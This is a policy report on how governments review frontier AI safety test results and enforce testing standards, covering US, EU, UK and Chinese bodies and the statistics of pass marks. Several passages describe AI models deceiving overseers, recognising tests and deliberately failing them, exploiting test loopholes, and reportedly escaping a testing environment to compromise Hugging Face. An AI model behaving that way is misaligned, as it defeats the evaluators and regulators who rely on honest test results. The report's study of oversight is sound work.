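# Government institutions for reviewing frontier AI safety test results and enforcing testing standards

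## From a test result to a government decision

Public bodies review frontier AI by collecting the results of safety tests on the most capable AI models, judging those results and, where the law lets them, acting on them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the boundary moves whenever a better model appears. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold for size or training compute. The US think tank Center for American Progress writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

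Developers test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Whether a government sees the results and can act on them depends on where the company operates and often on what the company has agreed to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses, so a country can have an AI safety office but nobody who can act on a bad test result.

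### What the tests look for

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves as intended, or whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using dangerous abilities, such as refusals, filters, and limits on access.

Cyber evaluations measure whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and combine the steps into an attack. The results are hard to interpret because defenders want the same ability, so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes how hard it is to restrict harmful uses without slowing defensive ones. A high score therefore warrants a close look but doesn't settle what anyone should do next.

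Tests for biological and chemical weapons measure whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make one, for instance by writing laboratory instructions or working out why a procedure failed. How much this help raises the risk in practice is quite uncertain, because making such weapons involves obstacles that good instructions don't remove. The test results are also often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such a finding is awkward for a reviewer because it doesn't prove a danger, yet the companies thought it serious enough to change how they released the models.

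Loss of control covers a model acting outside the limits its developer set, deceiving the people who oversee it, or copying itself elsewhere. To test for these behaviours, the tester has to watch the model over a long task. This matters more as companies deploy agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps with little human direction. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told AP in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that earlier methods checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a huge mistake while booking the right flight, and only a record of every step would show it.

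Testers also measure the strength of a model's safeguards. They try to get around its refusals with a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging a request so that the model answers what it should decline. This measurement is separate from the ones above. Testers want the safeguards off when they measure what a model can do, and on when they measure what a member of the public could get out of it. A developer can accurately report an alarming result with the safeguards off and a reassuring one with them on.

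All of these tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Anyone who receives only a score, without the test logs, has little chance of detecting such behavior.

### The six tasks of a review system

Six pieces of work lie between a safety evaluation and a government decision, and a review system has to assign each of them to someone:

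1. Writing the testing standard, the rule on how to run and report the evaluation and, where it goes that far, on what counts as a pass.
2. Running the test.
3. Receiving the result.
4. Assessing it, which means reaching a view on how dangerous the model is and how good the evidence is.
5. Deciding what follows: release, delay, restricted access, more safeguards, or no release.
6. Enforcing the decision against a developer who disagrees.

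In this report, reviewing authority means the legal power and duty to assess test results and reach a decision on them. An agency may never review the results if it has no duty to, and it can only give advice if it lacks the power to decide.

In US car safety, one agency handles several of these tasks. According to AP, researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards. For frontier models, different bodies handle different tasks, and no one is responsible for some of them.

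### One model, followed through

In this invented example, a company called Northgate plans to release a model called Osprey in six weeks. With Osprey's safeguards off, Northgate's testers tell it to break into a replica of a hospital network. It succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts, using a flaw that the maker of the network's software didn't know about. With the safeguards on, Osprey refuses until a tester finds a jailbreak after two days of work.

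Nobody can say whether 14 successes in 40 attempts is a fail without a standard. The success rate is 35% per attempt, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. The same model on the same network is therefore either "usually unsuccessful" or "very likely to get in", depending on how many tries the standard allows. The standard also has to specify the model's tools, time and computing power, and whether the score that counts is measured with safeguards on. Writing the standard requires people who have built such tests, and perhaps people with security clearance who know what real attackers can already do. If no public body writes it, Northgate will set its own standard and a competitor can choose a more lenient one.

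A related problem is that developers can't always read the government's standard. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, applies a classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary testing framework was final, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Publishing a cyber test may tell attackers what to aim for and developers what to train on, but keeping it secret leaves Northgate's engineers to guess what the standard requires.

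Next, someone outside Northgate should repeat the test. This requires staff who know how to run it, a secure place to run the model, and access to the unreleased model, including a version without safeguards. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does most of this work (it became CAISSI in autumn 2026, but this report calls it CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Commerce Department that has no regulatory power over AI developers. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allowed testing in classified settings. By then all five major US developers had agreed to give it early access, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI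 models*.

Staff and money are the tighter limits. AP puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026, which includes a share of a government loan. Either figure is small for a body that might have six weeks to examine Osprey and several other models.

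If no public body runs the test, either Northgate's own result stands alone or a private firm checks it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances is probably harder to fix, because a firm can hire more staff but cannot grant them clearances. Private testers also depend on the company's goodwill. AP notes that the large developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

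Receiving the result seems like clerical work and is easy to leave out. Northgate needs a named recipient and either a legal duty or an agreement to send the file. Without a named recipient, the result stays on Northgate's servers or reaches whichever official its executives happen to know. Along with the number 14, the file has to include the logs, the settings, the jailbreak and the flaw itself, which is dangerous in its own right until the software's maker fixes it. The recipient therefore needs good security. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could become a target.

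Assessors have to judge whether a criminal group with modest skills could use Osprey this way or only a state that doesn't need it, how long hospitals would take to install a fix, and whether people can already get the same help from another model. Cyber specialists can't answer all of this alone, which is partly why CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Assessors also need enough independence to deliver bad news. In November 2026 AP, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. If nobody has a duty to assess the test results, the most likely outcome is that nobody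 reaches a view on them before the release date.

Suppose CAISI's staff do conclude that Osprey should go only to hospitals and software makers for two months, so that they can fix the flaw first. CAISI can tell Northgate this, but Transformer reported in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies had a legal obligation to listen to CAISI. To turn the advice into a government decision, an official needs a legal power, grounds for using it and a deadline. Northgate would also want written reasons and somewhere to appeal. If no official has that power, Northgate decides for itself whether to release the model. The government may still act in a hurry, through whoever the president listens to. Transformer describes roughly this happening in June 2026, when the government decided to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI's own tests seem to have had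 little influence on that decision.

Enforcement requires a penalty or order that a court will uphold, and a way to detect breaches. Northgate might agree to the two months and then open access after three weeks, or release a version that differs from the one CAISI tested. Without an enforcer, the government could only ask Northgate to comply. Governments can use general powers for enforcement, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that this directive came three days after the launch of Fable 5, so the public already had the model. Commerce could still cut off a model that ran on its developer's servers. But if Northgate had published Osprey's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, no later order could have recalled the copies.

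### Voluntary and statutory review

A review is statutory when a law assigns it to a public body and requires the developer to cooperate, and voluntary when the developer takes part by agreement and can stop. The think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, largely because a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point more neutrally, warning of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

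In the United States, the line between voluntary and compulsory review has blurred. The president's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA's director determine which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass the classified threshold. A developer can't opt out of that label (Breaking Defense, 2026), but it can decline to hand over the model, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release. The Center for American Progress argues that the system is nevertheless "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks after the export controls were imposed on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and released it broadly only after the administration agreed.

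This is a persuasive description of the pressure on companies, but pressure doesn't give any agency the authority to review models. It doesn't require an agency to examine the next model, or give developers a published test to prepare for or a clear way to appeal. Statutory powers to block a dangerous model were still only proposals in December 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious ones in Congress. Companies that signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An external auditor is a private body that checks a developer's safety practices or test results. It can do some of the testing and assessment, but it cannot issue a government decision.

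Unlike CAISI, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the EU AI Act. Some US states have also passed or drafted their own laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by agreement and, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers.

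The table shows each main body's role in the six tasks. "By order" means the role is based on the US executive order, which binds agencies but leaves developers free to withhold a model.

| Body | Write standard | Run test | Receive result | Assess | Decide | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, advice only | None | None |
| NSA | By order, classified | Voluntary access before release | Voluntary | By order, cyber label only | None | None |
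| Commerce's export-control bureau | None | None | No regular channel | No set duty | Statutory, general export powers | Statutory |
| UK AISI | None binding | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, advice only | None | None |
| AI Office | Voluntary code of practice | Statutory | Statutory | Statutory | Statutory | Statutory |
| US state agencies | None | None | Statutory filings | Varies by state | None over release | Statutory, for breaches of state duties |

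## Standards bodies and how a testing standard becomes binding

Most of the published standards that a frontier developer could use come from NIST in the United States, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their standards work doesn't include judging a developer's results, and none of them can punish a developer for bad results. CAISI, which is part of NIST, does test models, but it can only give advice. A testing standard becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires a company to follow it. The people who then check compliance usually didn't write the standard.

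### What the standards bodies have published

NIST has published a good deal on frontier models, much of it as drafts. In January 2026 it released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the responses. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for the technical staff who run such tests at developers, customers or outside testers. The guide is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version.

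On 24 November, NIST released a draft closer to the weapons tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The comment period runs to 22 February 2027, so developers will not have a final version before then.

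NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, offers a four-stage method for designing an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations would use it to build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. This makes sense for a hospital and a bank that use AI for different things, but it won't produce a single pass mark for every frontier developer. In October, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent gets round its limits during training or evaluation. Executive Gov reports that the recommended steps include notifying the government.

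The ISO/IEC committee on AI, known as SC 42, is developing a series of standards for testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems (ISO, 2025). Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. It was in final draft as of ISO (2026).

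The parts that matter more for frontier models are further behind. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In April 2025, ISO had only registered it as a new project. Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers generative AI, and delegates from more than 35 national bodies discussed it at a meeting in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO lists Part 8 as under development. Its scope includes red teaming, the interpretation of results, and quality, which ISO treats as including safety. But it applies only to systems that take in text and return text, so agents that operate software for hours seem to fall outside it.

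The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the Singapore AI Safety Institute's guide for evaluators, has similar gaps. It excludes interpreting results, testing safeguards and testing agents, although it points readers to other guidance on agents, including AI 800-2. Someone reviewing the invented model Osprey, with its 14 successful break-ins in 40 attempts and its two-day jailbreak, would need help with all three.

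CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is working on standards for high-risk AI systems at the European Commission's request. The EU AI Act applies this label mainly to systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a frontier model isn't high-risk merely because it is very capable. The work has run late. In October 2025 the two bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as part of a plan to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

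The first resulting standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. A company could probably meet the standard in full without measuring whether a model can break into a network. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice instead.

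### How a standard acquires legal force

The most direct route is for a regulator to cite the standard in a rule. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's toy rule, for example, incorporates ASTM F963, a standard from a private body, so a toy that breaches the standard breaches federal law. The commission enforces the rule without ASTM's involvement. For frontier models, this route needs an agency with the power to regulate developers, a power NIST doesn't have. It would also be slow, because US rules normally cite a particular edition of a standard and the agency has to amend the rule to adopt a newer one. That delay is tolerable for toys, but a test of AI capabilities can go out of date within months.

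The European Union gets a similar effect without making the standard compulsory. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption on 12 July 2026 to legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

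A company can ignore a harmonised standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies. If it follows the standard, it is presumed to comply, though national market surveillance authorities can still investigate and rebut that presumption. For many high-risk systems, the company does the first check itself, and an authority checks only afterwards, if at all. The pressure to comply is also weak for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the late standards, and it postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

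The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the AI Office would then review compliance. But the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, so this route doesn't yet help frontier developers or anyone trying to hold them to account. Relying on harmonised standards also gives the members of a technical committee considerable influence over what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman handled a complaint from an organisation that had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI.

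Legislatures can also offer a legal defence to companies that follow a named standard. Texas did this in its 2025 AI law, HB 149. Among other things, the law protects a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so a court is usually the first to review compliance, after the attorney general brings a case. This arrangement costs the state little and gives companies a reason to keep good records. For a frontier model, however, the review may come too late, since the dispute usually starts after the harm.

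Governments can also write testing terms into their contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, announced that CAISI would help it evaluate models. It was also circulating a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to run its own evaluations. These would cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chose, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The buyer reviews compliance, and its main sanction is to stop buying. Governments can add such terms quickly because no legislature has to vote on them, but a developer that fails could still sell the same model to other customers. A buyer may also want terms that have little to do with safety. For example, the GSA draft would require contractors to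 let the government use their technology for "any lawful Government purpose".

The last route is a filing requirement: a company must submit its test results, or a statement about them, to an authority. The authority may not review the results. It might only store the filing or check that it is complete, or it might refuse to let the service launch. China's filing regime for generative AI is a useful case because its pass marks are public.

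### China's filing regime in numbers

In China, the binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, explains that technical standards support these rules with more specific requirements. Companies whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), through its provincial offices.

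The current standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so its force comes from the filing rules. The standards committee TC260 was in charge of it, and the drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. TC260 isn't a regulator, but according to Tech Jacks Solutions, regulators such as the CAC refer to its specifications when they enforce the rules.

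The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out three tests of a model's output. For each test, the assessor builds a bank of questions and draws a random sample from it.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
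| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

With the smallest samples allowed, a service can pass the first test with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the second test and no more than 15 of the 300 in the third. The third test prevents a model from passing by refusing almost everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's system, history, customs and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might block altogether. If the model misses any of these thresholds, its output is non-compliant. The assessor must refresh the question banks at least once a month.

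The standard refers only to the "relevant main oversight departments", without naming the CAC, and doesn't specify what happens to a company that fails. In practice, if the CAC refuses a company's filing, the company can't lawfully offer the service to the public in mainland China. It can correct the faults and file again, and the 2023 measures don't stop it from developing the model or using it internally. It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release models.

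The bigger limitation is that the 31 risks mainly concern content, such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of intellectual property, defamation and unreliable medical information. The standard includes some security work, such as checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. But none of its pass marks concerns whether a model can attack a network or help someone make a weapon, so Osprey could pass all three tests in the table.

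### Why a pass mark is hard to write

Content tests are fairly easy to quantify because testers can ask many questions quickly. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%. Testing whether an agent can break into a network may take hours per attempt, and the testers have to reset the network each time, so they run far fewer attempts.

Suppose that a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the standard sets a limit of 20%. The observed rate, 30%, is over the limit. But the limit is presumably meant for the model's true success rate, the one it would show over a very large number of attempts, and ten attempts give only a rough idea of that. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a result. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

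(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The true rate could be half the limit or three times the limit, so the test settles nothing.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Compared with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% | Unsettled |
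| 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% to 19% | Below |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | Unsettled |
| 14 of 40 (Osprey) | 35% | 22% to 50% | Above |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% | Above |

Ten failed attempts in a row aren't enough to show that a model is under the limit; testers need 16. If the limit were 1%, which might be more fitting where a single success could kill many people, they would need 381 failed attempts in a row.

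Standards bodies have to decide whether uncertainty in a test result counts for or against the developer. If a model fails whenever its observed rate is above 20%, then 3 of 10 is a fail. If it fails only when the whole confidence interval is above 20%, then 3 of 10 is a pass, and developers have a reason to run small tests, because these give wide intervals that rarely lie entirely above the limit. If it passes only when the whole interval is below 20%, then both 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 are fails, and the developer has to run more attempts. This last rule seems the most sensible for grave dangers, although it would also delay some harmless models. The Chinese standard uses the observed rate. This matters less with 1,000 questions, but a model with a true rate of 89% would still have about a one-in-six chance of reaching the 90% mark on a single sample.

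Even a hundred attempts on a replica of one hospital's network only show how the model does on that network, while the regulator presumably cares about hospitals in general. NIST's AI 800-3, a publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. Executive Gov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations. NIST uses generalised linear mixed models for this, which in simple cases estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. A standard with a 20% limit would have to specify which kind of accuracy the limit applies to.

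Government testers already publish the uncertainty in their results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with others on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it gives a 95% interval for each score. Readers can use these scores to compare the models, but it is much harder to decide what level of this ability is too high.

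The success rate also depends on how hard the testers try. They choose the time limit, the tools and the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes and run programs. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts after an afternoon's preparation might succeed in 7 of 10 after a skilled team has spent a month on it. A developer that wants to release its model therefore has a reason to stop early. A standard can require a minimum effort, but tools keep improving, and attackers can put in more effort than the standard requires.

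In comments on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. In a cyber test, for example, one model might break into the same three of ten networks every time and never the other seven, while another might have a 30% chance against each of the ten. Both score 30%, but with five tries at each network, the second model has about an 83% chance of getting into any given one. Evaluators who set a pass mark based on the average alone would treat the two models as equally dangerous.

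The score also depends on whether the safeguards are on or off, so a standard probably needs a limit for each condition. It also needs a rule on how long testers should spend attempting jailbreaks before they call the safeguards sound.

Refusals are hard to score when a question has both good and bad uses. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. They answered most questions even when they recognised that the question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern. It isn't obvious what pass mark would fit these results.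 A cap on accuracy would penalise a model for knowing chemistry, and requiring a high refusal rate would shut out legitimate chemists. China's 95% refusal mark works only because someone has already sorted the questions into ones to refuse and ones to answer, which is hard to do for dual-use chemistry.

If a model recognises tests and deliberately fails them, running more attempts won't correct the error. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40%, but it recognises half of its attempts as tests and fails those on purpose. Testers would measure about 20%. If they saw 200 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would be 18% to 23%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but Bengio and colleagues describe a trend of models more often telling tests from real use, which makes it a serious worry for anyone writing a limit.

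Secret test questions also help with the problem that models may have seen the questions in training. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones. In July 2026 NIST launched AITE, a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unseen data makes it harder for a model to pass from memory, but the model can still notice that it is being tested or attack the system that runs the test. AITE starts with models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet test for dangerous abilities. If a secret test became binding, a developer would struggle to contest a fail.

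## The Commerce Department: from compulsory reports to voluntary testing

An October 2023 executive order had the Commerce Department require developers to report their test results, but President Trump ended the arrangement in January 2025. The department now relies on voluntary agreements under which developers let CAISI test their models. The order gave Commerce a legal right to the results but no access to the models. Commerce now often gets that access, though developers can withdraw it. Neither arrangement let Commerce stop a release, and it had to use export controls when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

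### What Executive Order 14110 required

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, so Osprey, the invented model from earlier in this report, could have met it even if no tester had found a jailbreak.

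This definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. The order therefore used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own technical conditions. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

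Before training starts, a company can calculate how much computing power it will use and so whether it has to report. But computing power is a weak measure of danger, because models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do, and better training methods get more ability out of the same hardware. The 2026 order instead uses a classified test of cyber ability, which measures the danger more directly but can't be run until the model exists.

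Companies over the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, along with any steps taken to reduce the risks found. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

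Because of the word "any", the interim duty covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a company that tested less had less to report. Guidance from NIST could have narrowed this gap by setting out which tests to run and how. According to NIST, its AI Safety Institute got as far as a second public draft of its guidelines.

### The legal basis in the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. It also lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the country's industrial base can do. Earlier orders had passed this power to Commerce, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs export controls.

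BIS therefore had to justify a duty to report safety tests as a matter of defence supply. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), it reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that foreign competitors are building the most capable models into their own defence products. BIS concluded that the government needs to know how many American companies can build such models, whether the models are reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous abilities, because the defence industry has to prepare for adversaries who use the models to develop weapons.

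The argument for covering safety depends mostly on the last step, which seems reasonable for tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons. A test of whether a model can copy itself is less closely linked to defence supply. A company might have challenged the use of the Act on these grounds, but the order ended before there was a final rule to challenge.

### The reporting rule Commerce proposed

BIS started with a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, which it sent to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. On 11 September it proposed turning this into a standing duty. The process would have worked as follows:

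1. Each quarter, a company notifies BIS if it has carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends questions, which have to cover training, the security of the weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. The company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
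4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, a small burden for a firm that can afford such a training run.

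The proposed timetable was a poor fit for decisions about releases because it didn't tie any report to a release date. Suppose that Northgate, Osprey's developer, has answered BIS's spring questions by the end of May, and that Osprey breaks into the replica hospital network on 1 June. Osprey launches on 13 July. Northgate's next quarterly notice is due on 15 July, and it then has 30 days to answer whatever BIS asks. Unless BIS sent more questions in June, officials might first read about the break-in in the middle of August.

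### What Commerce could do with a bad result

Even a timely report wouldn't have let Commerce delay Osprey's release, because for test results the order used only the Defense Production Act's power to require companies to provide information. The Act also includes stronger powers, for instance over how companies allocate materials.

According to the proposal in the Federal Register, the government could use the information to decide whether to encourage the development of particular models, whether defence contractors could rely on a model, and whether to invest in countering a dangerous ability. BIS also mentioned ensuring adequate safeguards against theft or misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors. This was the closest the proposal came to providing a response to a bad result, but it didn't give BIS a way to make a company add a safeguard.

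The public couldn't have put much pressure on the company either, because the Act forbids officials to publish information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, and some of the results would be dangerous to publish. But it would also have kept outside researchers from checking whether BIS understood the reports.

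The reports would still have had some value. Officials would have known up to six months ahead which companies were planning large training runs, and could have legally required them to answer follow-up questions. An executive who has to tell the government in writing about a dangerous ability may also think harder about releasing the model. The size of these effects is hard to judge because the standing system never started. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024.

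President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the instruction for Commerce to require reports, which was the basis for the proposed rule, and NIST's assignment to write red-team guidance. The Defense Production Act didn't change, so a later president could try the same approach without a vote in Congress, though a successor could cancel it just as quickly. The AI Safety Institute also survived, because its work with developers was based on agreements.

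### The agreements with developers

The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and didn't include other frontier developers.

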